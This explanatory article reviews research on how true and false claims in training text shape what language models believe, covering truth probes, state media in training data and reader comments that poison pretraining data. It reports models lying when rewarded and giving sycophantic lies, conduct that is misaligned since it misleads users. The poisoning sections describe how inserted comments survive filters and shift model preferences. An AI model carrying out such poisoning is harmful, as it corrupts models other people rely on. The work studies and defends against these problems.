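# How mixing true and false claims in training documents affects what language models believe

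## What is a mixed document, and what does it mean for a model to believe a claim?

A mixed document is a single text in a language model's training data that contains both true and false claims. Examples include a newspaper report with one invented quotation and an encyclopedia article that gets a date wrong. The large text collections that language models learn from contain many such documents. Which claims a model treats as true after training on them depends on how the true and false claims are combined, and the answer can also change with how a researcher measures it.

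### How a language model learns from text

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers run the model over a vast amount of text and adjust its weights, the numbers it computes with, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text. Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or false. In finetuning, developers then train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, for instance to make it follow instructions. If they instead train the finished model on new plain text, as in pretraining, researchers call this continual pretraining.

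A language model passes each token through a stack of layers before predicting the next token. Each layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers for the token, called its hidden state. These hidden states are the model's internal activity. A token's hidden state can contain information from all the tokens before it, so researchers usually read the hidden state of the last token in a sentence.

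A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on hidden states. To build one, a researcher collects the hidden states for many sentences with known labels, true or false, and fits one weight to each number in the list. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write the result as

p(true) = σ(w · h), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where h is the hidden state minus the average hidden state, and w is the list of weights. Geometrically, w is an arrow in the space of hidden states. If true sentences lie further along the arrow than false ones, w is a truth direction.

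### Four arrangements of true and false claims

Consider an invented news item about an invented town:

> The river Marle flooded the town of Esterby on Tuesday night. Firefighters moved 340 residents to a school. The mayor had ordered the flood gates left open. The water reached 2.1 metres at the old bridge. Two residents drowned. The regional government has promised money for repairs.

Suppose the gates were shut, as the rules require, and nobody died. Then the third and fifth sentences are false, and the other four are true.

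An editor could put the four true sentences in one article and the two false ones in another. Neither article would be a mixed document, although the training data would still contain both kinds of claim. One false sentence would then be evidence that the next is false too, and according to the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, natural text follows this pattern to some degree.

With random interleaving, a coin toss decides whether the writer reports a fact or makes something up in each sentence, so knowing whether one sentence is true doesn't help predict whether the next one is. The item above might have been written this way, but six sentences are too few to tell. Random interleaving describes how a whole collection of documents was produced, and a reader would need many of those documents to distinguish it from a deliberate pattern.

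A propagandist would more likely choose which claim to falsify. They might change the fifth sentence to "Nobody drowned" and leave the one about the mayor unchanged. A reader who checked any of the other five sentences would find it correct. Here the surrounding sentences do carry information about truth, but it is misleading for the one claim that matters.

A single sentence can also mix truth and falsehood, as in "The river flooded Esterby on Tuesday night because the mayor had ordered the flood gates left open." If the flood happened but the mayor gave no such order, a single label for the sentence can't show which part is false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made simpler examples by joining two statements about cities with "and". Each half was true with probability 1/√2, independently of the other, so that half of the joined sentences were true, which means about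 83% of the false ones contained one true half. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that probes fitted to single statements could distinguish true "and" sentences from false ones in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. This is evidence about how a model represents a half-true sentence it reads, but neither team trained a model on mixed documents.

### Three measures of belief

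Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs in the sense that people do. The philosophical paper *Are language models rational?* (2024) accepts that models represent the world, but points out that not every representation is a belief, because a belief is defective if it is untrue, while other mental states are judged by other standards. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like.

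A more practical test is whether talk of belief helps to predict what a model does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently worded prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains, including kidney disease screening. They used some of a model's responses to a case to infer a single number, its degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other responses. The predictions ranked the responses well for the most capable models (0.8 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and much less well for weaker ones. Talk of belief is therefore useful for predicting what strong models do, at least on yes-or-no questions. Below, a model's belief means what the model treats as true, which researchers measure in three ways.

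The simplest way to test whether a model believes a claim is to ask it a question such as "Did the mayor order the flood gates left open?" many times and count how often it gives each answer. Answers change with the wording of the question, and a model may give no clear reply, so *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) sorted them into correct, poisoned (matching the false claim in the training text) and ambiguous.

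The same team also computed the log-likelihood preference, which bypasses the written answer. For a question x, a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻, it is

log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x).

The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. A positive value means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. The measure is finer than a count of answers, but it favours one answer even when the model has no information about the fact. It also tends to penalise long answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. Churina and colleagues used it to follow models through continual pretraining on texts that each gave either the true or the false version of a fact, so they mixed true and false claims across documents rather than within them.

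A researcher takes a probe reading by running the claim through the model and applying a classifier, called a probe, to the hidden state. The reading shows what the probe can extract from the model's internal activity, but not whether the model uses that information when it answers.

The three can conflict. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

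| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Going by its answers, the model believes that BMW makes the bus. The log-likelihood preference for "Volvo" over "BMW" is ln 0.012 − ln 0.761, or about −4.15, which also favors BMW. The probe ranks the two correct answers highest, but it gives even "Volvo Buses" less than 0.5, so it would have rejected all four candidates if used as a yes-or-no detector. Across about 1,700 questions and three models, Gekhman and colleagues found that the probe ranked answers better than any score they took from the models' outputs, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The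 experiment used ordinary finished models and did not involve either kind of document mixing.

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined two older models and found that gaps between a model's output and a probe seldom looked like concealment. In one example, a model's output favoured "yes" to "Is Sting a police officer?" while the probe favoured "no". In most disagreements, either the output or the probe was unsure, and cases where both were confident and opposed were common in only one of three question sets. Probes also have an advantage because researchers fit them to labelled examples, while the model answers without that training. When the team finetuned one of the models on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets.

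### Honesty and accuracy

A model can state a falsehood because it believes it, or despite believing otherwise. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish these cases by comparing the model's statement, its belief and the facts. A model is accurate if its belief matches the facts. It lies if it makes a statement that conflicts with its belief in order to get someone to accept the statement as true. The researchers identify the belief by asking a neutral question three times and looking for a consistent answer. They get the statement by asking about the same matter in a situation that rewards lying.

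A model that has learned from the news item that the mayor ordered the gates left open, and says so when a resident asks, is honest but wrong. Another model may accurately believe that the gates were shut, yet be dishonest because it writes a press release for the mayor's opponent that blames the mayor. Ren and colleagues found that, among 27 models current in early 2025, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60).

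Honesty monitors use a model's internal activity to judge whether it believes what it says, so this distinction limits what they can detect. At best, they can detect when a model states a claim it doesn't believe, as in a press release. They can't detect an honest error, where the model believes the false claim, if training on that claim has changed the model's hidden states along with its answers. Whether training does change the hidden states is a separate question.

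### Marks and Tegmark's experiments

Much of the research on truth directions goes back to a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark. They wanted to know whether a model has one representation of truth that covers different subjects, or only features that correlate with truth on a particular list of sentences. They used fixed templates to write lists of short, uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also wrote versions of some of the statements with "not". They tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2.

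In the two larger models, true and false statements on the same list formed visibly separate clusters. Probes trained on one list also worked on others. One trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy.

Marks and Tegmark give two reasons to doubt that such a probe only detects probable text. First, truth and probability often differ in negated sentences. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Second, they fitted probes to text that made no factual claims and differed only in whether its last token was likely. These probes did worse than chance on some of the true/false lists.

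They then gave the model two translation claims labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new claim to label. While the model processed the new claim, they added the truth direction to its hidden states or subtracted it. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels false claims TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or labels true claims FALSE as confidently as it labels false ones). With a direction from the city statements and their negations, the intervention on the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for shifting false claims toward TRUE and 0.97 for shifting true claims toward FALSE.

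That direction was the average hidden state of true statements minus the average for false ones. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, found a direction in the same data that scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. A probe can apparently classify sentences correctly and still miss the direction that most affects the output. The direction for merely probable text also did fairly well, at 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and probability are closely correlated in the translation claims, so plausibility may account for part of the effect.

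All of this concerns single sentences shown to models that had finished training. It bears on mixing neither within documents nor across them.

### Where such probes carry over

Later teams tested the same idea on other models and harder material, again without mixing true and false claims in training. Most report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

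Negation was an early problem for truth probes. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat guessing on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B but on all six in the much stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which suggests that models develop a consistent truth direction as they become more capable. Results also depend on the layer. In an 8-billion-parameter model, Poulis and colleagues found that probes on early layers scored near 0 on negated sentences, while probes on middle layers scored well.

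Probes also carry over poorly to statements that take more steps to check. At layer 25 of 32 in the same model, a probe trained to check counts over two cities scored 0.57 on counts over five. A probe trained on the longer counts scored 0.82, so the layer contained the information, but along a different direction.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth instead. Probes carried over well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A probe fitted to all the domains together did well on each of them. Probes carried over to sycophancy better in base models than in their post-trained chat versions. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, had found that post-training left the truth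 direction almost unchanged, but they tested simple factual statements, so the two results are compatible.

The separation between true and false statements also depends on wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that it shrank when they added typos, scrambled the word order or translated the statements. They fitted new probes to the altered statements, so the drop reflects a change in the hidden states, not just probes that weren't trained on such text. The probability that the model gave to "true" when asked also became a less reliable indicator of truth. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tested probes on small models' own free-form answers. Probes trained on one question set scored only between 0.57 and 0.74 on two others, even though they were non-linear and mostly beat linear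 ones.

In nearly all of these studies, the researchers label statements by the facts, but they choose facts on which almost all text agrees. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. Marks and Tegmark concede that their statements do not distinguish what is true from what people commonly believe. If thirty websites copied the claim about the mayor of Esterby and one printed a correction, a truth direction might well place the copied claim on the true side.

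## How does real disinformation combine truth with falsehood, and does it reach training data?

Disinformation can mislead through a false fact, a false cause, a distorted emphasis or an omission. The news item about the flood in Esterby could do so in any of these ways:

| Where the falsehood lies | What the article prints | What is true | Is any sentence false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Two residents drowned. | Nobody died in the flood. | Yes |
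| Cause | The river flooded the town because the mayor had ordered the gates left open. | The river did flood the town, but the gates were shut. | Yes, though half of it is true |
| Emphasis | Most of the article is about a healthy resident who died a week after the flood. | The death had nothing to do with the flood. | No |
| Omission | The mayor has refused to discuss the flood gates. | The mayor did refuse, but the gates were shut. | No |

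A false fact or a false cause makes an otherwise accurate article a mixed document. Emphasis and omission can give readers a false belief even when every sentence is true, so an article that misleads only in these ways isn't mixed, and even perfect sentence-by-sentence fact-checking would find no errors in it.

### Misleading with true statements

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, studied how people mislead each other in negotiations. They define paltering as misleading someone with true statements. It differs from lying, which uses false statements, and from silently leaving a mistaken belief uncorrected.

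In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems. Participants were randomly split into two groups, and both could tell the truth. The first group could instead lie and say that the car had never had problems. The second could instead palter, or mislead with true statements, by saying that the car drove smoothly and had started without trouble in very cold weather the week before, while leaving out the two failures. In the first group 55% chose to lie, and in the second 71% chose to palter, although the lie offered an 80% chance of a sale and the palter only 60%. Participants also rated the palter as more ethical than the lie. The sale was imaginary, with a bonus of one dollar, but the result suggests that people who want to mislead often prefer true statements if they have suitable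 ones.

The same team surveyed 184 executives. Of these, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied outright that often. The survey calls for more caution than the experiment. One of the researchers, Francesca Gino, was later accused of falsifying data in other studies. Three co-authors state on Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about the origin of the paper's data, that she helped collect the data for the survey but not for the experiment.

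In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how misleading but accurate stories affect a large audience. In experiments with 18,725 participants, they measured how headlines about COVID-19 vaccines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They then used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in the United States in early 2021, weighting each by its number of views.

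Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more harm than unflagged ones when people saw them. False claims lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, likewise describes the average effect of misinformation on intentions as small. But the flagged links received only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the paper, unflagged stories that encouraged doubt lowered intentions by 2.28 points per Facebook user and flagged ones by 0.05, a 46-fold difference.

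More than 50 million users saw a *Chicago Tribune* story with a headline that began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". The headline was accurate but misleading, because it gave prominence to one death whose cause nobody had yet established and left out how rare such deaths were.

These figures are predicted changes in intentions, not counts of people who refused a vaccine. Unflagged stories may also be inaccurate, because fact-checkers may never have looked at them. The 46-fold difference doesn't apply to language models. On Facebook a story's influence grew with its audience, but a model is trained on a page as often as the page appears in the data. The *Tribune* story might have no more influence on a model than an article that hardly anyone opened.

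### True events, misleading causes

Russian state television has often reported bad economic news accurately and shifted the blame for it. Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal analysed 305,061 reports that Channel 1, the country's largest state-controlled channel, published between 1999 and 2016. They summarise the study in the Comparative Politics Newsletter (2018).

They first looked for censorship. A channel that hides bad news should mention the stock market less after heavy losses than after large gains, but Channel 1 mentioned it about equally often. They then asked coders whether reports presented economic indicators positively or negatively, and found that the tone followed the real figures. Finally, 544 Russian-speaking coders read 6,706 fragments of economic news and recorded whether each contained good or bad news for the economy and whom it credited or blamed. Channel 1 attributed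 about a quarter of the good news to Vladimir Putin, but almost none of the bad. It attributed a larger share of the bad news than of the good to foreign powers.

The falsehood here is in the causes the reports give, and only the pattern across many reports reveals it. Rozenas and Stukal counted attributions without checking whether each was correct, and some of the blame on foreign powers may well have been fair. A single report that gives the right exchange rate and blames foreign sanctions could be entirely accurate.

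Channel 1 treated some other subjects differently. In *How Autocrats Use Statistics*, an interview for the podcast Stats and Stories, Rozenas said that Russian state media do suppress news of protests and official corruption. Rozenas's explanation is that viewers notice rising prices, whereas a person in a distant province can't tell whether a protest took place in St Petersburg. If so, propagandists tell the truth about subjects the audience can check and limit their falsehoods to the rest. The Nazi party instructed propagandists in its 1927 guidelines to "take truth and only truth as the foundation", and Joseph Goebbels advised them to interpret unwelcome facts instead of distorting them.

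All of this research concerns how people write and read, and none of it involved training a language model.

### Two ways for disinformation to reach a chatbot's answers

A false article can influence a chatbot through training or retrieval. Training on the article changes the model's weights. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web while preparing an answer and adds the pages it finds to the model's input. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so the effect ends once the search no longer returns the article. Only training can change what a model treats as true when the article isn't in its input.

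Audits of the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin news in many languages, ask chatbots about false stories from the network and count how often they repeat the stories or link to its sites. A link is good evidence of retrieval. A repeated claim without a link could come from retrieval or training, and its source may be some other site. To attribute the answer to training, an auditor would at least have to turn web search off, and then find the network's text in the training data or get the model to reproduce distinctive passages from it. These counts therefore can't establish that the network has changed any model's weights.

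### State media in training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, gathered evidence about influence through training data in six studies, five of them on China. They define "state-coordinated media" as news that the state has scripted or selected. Such news can be accurate, and they didn't check its claims, so the studies measure political slant rather than belief in falsehoods.

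The first study searched CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models. The researchers had 530,694 newspaper articles that they could trace to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader Xi Jinping. To find copies, they counted every run of five words in two documents and compared the counts. If neither document repeats a run, the measure they used, cosine similarity, comes to

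similarity = k / √(m × n),

where m and n are the numbers of runs in the two documents and k is the number they share. It is 0 if the documents have no run in common and 1 if they have all of them in common. The team counted 0.2 or more as a match. By this formula, a page that reprints a 500-run article in full scores √(500 / n), which stays at or above 0.2 until the page is 25 times as long as the article. A matching page can therefore consist mostly of other text.

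About 3.1 million Chinese-language pages (1.64% of the total) matched, roughly 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have kept most of the copied text. The method also finds partial copies, so some of these pages probably combine state text with other material. The team didn't measure how many do, or whether the state text or the other material was false.

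OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so for the second study the researchers tested what five of the companies' models had memorised. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. By the team's estimate the state phrases were also less predictable, so the models weren't just guessing stock expressions and had probably seen the text in training.

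Exposure to propaganda in training data doesn't by itself show that a model was influenced. In the third study, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on relatively little Chinese text, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on articles that the government had scripted, another on other state-controlled articles with similar topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages with no match to state-coordinated media. They then used English text to train each version to follow instructions, and asked it 144 questions about China.

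After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on random web pages both said yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that China is a democratic country.

Because the researchers chose the training text for each version, they can attribute these differences to that text. Subject matter alone is unlikely to explain the effect, since the comparison included articles on similar topics and dates. But all three collections moved the answers in the same direction to some degree, so part of the change comes from Chinese-language text in general. The researchers measured slant from the model's answers. They varied the source of whole documents, not the mixture of true and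 false claims within or across them.

The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese, and it carried over most to languages that share written characters with it, such as Japanese. If commercial models have learned from state media in the same way, they should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China.

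The researchers then used a language model to judge answers from more systems. The answers to Chinese questions were more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The fifth study found the same tendency with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. These models are now old, but the team repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with the newest models available at publication.

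The researchers chose the language of each question, so the language caused the difference in the answers. The reason is less certain. State media in the training data would explain it, but so would a more favourable tone in ordinary Chinese writing, or differences in how the companies finetuned their models in the two languages.

The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. If a country had little press freedom, models tended to favour its government more in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude Opus judged Anthropic's, so neither company's models had an independent judge. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study settles the matter, but argue that state control of the media is the best explanation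 for all six together. There is strong evidence that state-coordinated text enters training data and can change a model's answers. It is unknown how much of the slant in commercial models this text accounts for, because nobody outside the companies can train the same model without it.

### False passages in reader comments

Scripted news reaches training data because many sites copy it. Outsiders can also add text directly to a page that accepts comments. A false comment under an accurate article creates a document that mixes true and false claims.

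Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would survive the steps that turn web pages into training data. They worked on stored copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced real comments there with short texts of about 37 words. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. When they extracted the plain text from those pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments were still in it. Of the pages concerned, 5.5% then passed the filters that developers use to discard unsuitable pages. The overall probability is

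0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

So if someone tried to add a comment to every page in the archive, about 13 in 10,000 pages would enter the training data with the comment. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training collection whose filters the team used. The estimate is of what could happen and doesn't measure how much poisoned text training data contains today. It may be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a stored page doesn't reveal. The share could also be higher or lower for other developers, whose filters may be looser or stricter.

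Some inserted text, such as the content of automatically placed advertisements, doesn't appear in the text extracted from web pages for training. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. This removed most inserted text that looked unnatural, such as strings meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived.

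### Why page-level filters miss false passages

The filters in this experiment work in three stages, each of which keeps or discards whole pages. Simple rules about things like length, repetition and blocked addresses kept 28.8% of the pages with comments. Tests for English text kept 40.4% of those that remained, and a classifier that scores writing quality kept 47.1% of the rest, leaving 5.5% overall. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%, so most of the losses were not due to the inserted text.

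A short passage has little influence on the score of a long page. Suppose a simplified filter averages a quality score over all the words of a page and requires at least 0.7. A 1,000-word page contains 960 words of good prose that score 0.8 and a 40-word comment that scores 0.1. The page as a whole gets

0.96 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.772,

and passes, comment included. The filter would have rejected the comment if it had scored it separately. If developers set the threshold high enough to exclude this page, they would also lose many good ones.

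Scoring smaller pieces of text would solve only part of the problem, because these filters don't measure truth. "Two residents drowned" is as well written as "Nobody drowned", so a quality classifier has no basis for scoring one higher than the other. Researchers have tried screening individual claims in medical text, but that requires a reliable record of facts to check them against.

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the main text, give less weight to pages that anyone can write on, and compare copies of the same page over time to spot additions. All three measures depend on the false passage coming from someone other than the page's author. They would catch a false comment under the Esterby article but not a false cause given in the article itself. They would also do little about state-coordinated text that a site chose to reprint.

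### What inserted text does to a model's preferences

Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes from scratch to test whether inserted text would affect them. They added short questions and answers that favoured one company over a competitor, for instance Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. This text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all training tokens. Poison ratios differ from these rates because they count only the texts about a given fact. Even 0.001% of all tokens may be a large share of the training text about whether Citroën is better than Renault.

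The team measured the result with a version of the log-likelihood preference. They counted how often the model gave the higher probability to the answer that favoured the promoted company, using pairs of answers that were identical except for swapped company names. Models trained on clean data did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table gives the change from a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, before and after the team finetuned the models to follow instructions.

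| Parameters | Before, 0.001% | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

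Before instruction tuning, small amounts of inserted text affected larger models more. At the lowest insertion rate, the effect rose from 3 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest insertion rate, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and about 14% in the largest.

The inserted texts in the table carried labels marking them as conversations between a user and an assistant, and a filter could easily detect those labels. Without them, the text had almost the same effect on the largest model before tuning (+18.2 points) but none afterwards (−0.3). Part of this decline may come from the test, because the team questioned the tuned models in a chat format that the unlabelled text did not use.

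By contrast, the slant in Waight and colleagues' experiment was still strong after instruction tuning. Their model was ten times as large as Graf and colleagues' largest, and they measured written answers rather than probabilities. The state articles were also the last plain text their model was trained on before tuning, whereas Graf and colleagues mixed small amounts of poisoned text into the data throughout pretraining. Any of these differences could explain why the slant lasted while the effect Graf and colleagues measured mostly faded.

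Graf and colleagues estimated which comments survive filtering. Those comments were on ordinary web pages, so the estimate concerns mixing within documents. Their training experiment varied the amount of inserted text in the data as a whole. It didn't compare a passage surrounded by accurate text with the same passage on its own, so it doesn't test the effect of mixing within documents.

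## Why would a model trained to predict text learn to separate true from false?

If the training data contains both a myth and its correction, pretraining rewards a language model for predicting both. This explains why models can repeat either one, but not why their hidden states would separate true statements from false ones. Two related explanations rest on the idea that the claims in a text tend to be true or false together. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that a model infers what kind of author wrote a text, and from that how accurate the rest of the text will be. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a model can learn to separate true from false even when the text has no stylistic clues about its author.

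### Truthful and untruthful authors

A health agency and a conspiracy site differ in what they claim about vaccines and in how they write. A model that can identify the kind of source from a text's first lines can predict the rest better. Joshi and colleagues call each source an agent and call a group of sources with shared features a persona. No source is right about everything, so in their account a model can learn a general distinction between true and false only by connecting sources that are accurate about different subjects. It might connect them by their formal style or their agreement on certain facts.

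Joshi and colleagues first tested whether a model settles on a persona before it answers. They gave Alpaca, a version of LLaMA finetuned to follow instructions, questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. A linear probe then predicted whether the answer would be truthful, using only the hidden states for the question. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was about 65%. The probe did better than chance in five of the six largest topics, so it wasn't just detecting the subject. But it can't have been detecting whether Alpaca's answer was true, because Alpaca hadn't answered yet. It may have picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it, as Joshi and colleagues suggest, or how hard the question was.

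Next they finetuned Alpaca on either true or false answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on different ones. The facts in the training answers don't help with the test questions. For example, learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help with a question about weather and climate. For comparison, they also finetuned Alpaca on two ordinary question sets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

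| Finetuning | TruthfulQA, rated by a model | TruthfulQA, rated by the researchers | Second set of misconceptions, rated by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

A fifth of the questions was enough for the full improvement, which suggests that finetuning switched Alpaca to a persona it had already learned. A simpler explanation for part of the result could be that Alpaca learned to contradict the question, since many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On the second set, training on true answers raised the score by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10. The 23-point fall after training on false answers is better evidence that truthfulness carries over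 between subjects. The finetuning answers were all true or all false in each case, so this experiment involved neither kind of mixing.

Joshi and colleagues then trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic, which let them control who was truthful about what. Each training text was an author's name followed by one equation. Every operator had two possible meanings, and the researchers chose one at random to count as true. In one version of the data, two authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each author was truthful about different operators, so there was no generally truthful group. When models were trained on the first version, probes predicted more accurately whether an upcoming answer would be true, even for operators that the researchers had not used to fit the probes.

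The researchers also left some combinations of author and operator out of the model's training. If the data contained a truthful group, the model favoured the true answer for an author who had been truthful about the other operators. Without such a group, it favoured the false answer for the most truthful of these authors, because the author with the most similar record was wrong about the missing operator. Probes recovered both the true answer (92% to 100% accuracy) and the false one (79% to 96%) from the same hidden state. Control probes for unrelated answers reached at most 48% and 25%. The model seems to compute both answers and then choose between them based on the author.

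In the arithmetic data, true and false claims appear in separate documents. The results also show a limit of the persona explanation. A random choice decided which meaning was true, so the model had no way to recognise truth itself and instead learned which authors agree with each other. Authors who shared the same false beliefs would form an equally good persona.

### A toy world without stylistic clues

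Ravfogel and colleagues start from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax may go on to write that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can then expect more false claims to follow.

To test whether this alone is enough, they invented a world in which every text has four tokens, x y x′ y′. The tokens x and x′ are subjects, and y and y′ are the attributes the text gives them, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from all the attributes. A hidden truth bit T is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

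The toy world mixes true and false documents that use the same words in the same format, so a model can distinguish them only by whether their statements are correct. Each document contains only true statements or only false ones, except in the rare case where a random draw in a false document happens to be correct.

### How much the truth bit is worth

Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute and now has to predict y′. Its training loss, measured in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Let A be the number of attributes. A model that ignores the truth bit does best by giving the correct attribute the probability

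ρ + (1 − ρ)/A,

and each of the others (1 − ρ)/A. A model that has the bit can give the correct attribute a probability of 1 when T = 1, and spread its probability evenly, 1/A each, when T = 0. If A is large, the losses are:

| Text | How often | Loss without the bit | Loss with the bit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | ρ | −log₂ ρ | 0 | −log₂ ρ |
| False | 1 − ρ | log₂ A − log₂(1 − ρ) | log₂ A | −log₂(1 − ρ) |

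Weighting each saving by how often it occurs gives the average gain, which is the binary entropy of ρ:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

The gain is greatest at ρ = 0.5, where it is 1 bit. At ρ = 0.99 it is only about 0.08 bits, and most of that comes from the 1% of texts that are false. In each of those, the gain is 6.6 bits, because the model no longer puts nearly all its probability on the correct attribute, although the bit doesn't reveal which false attribute will come next.

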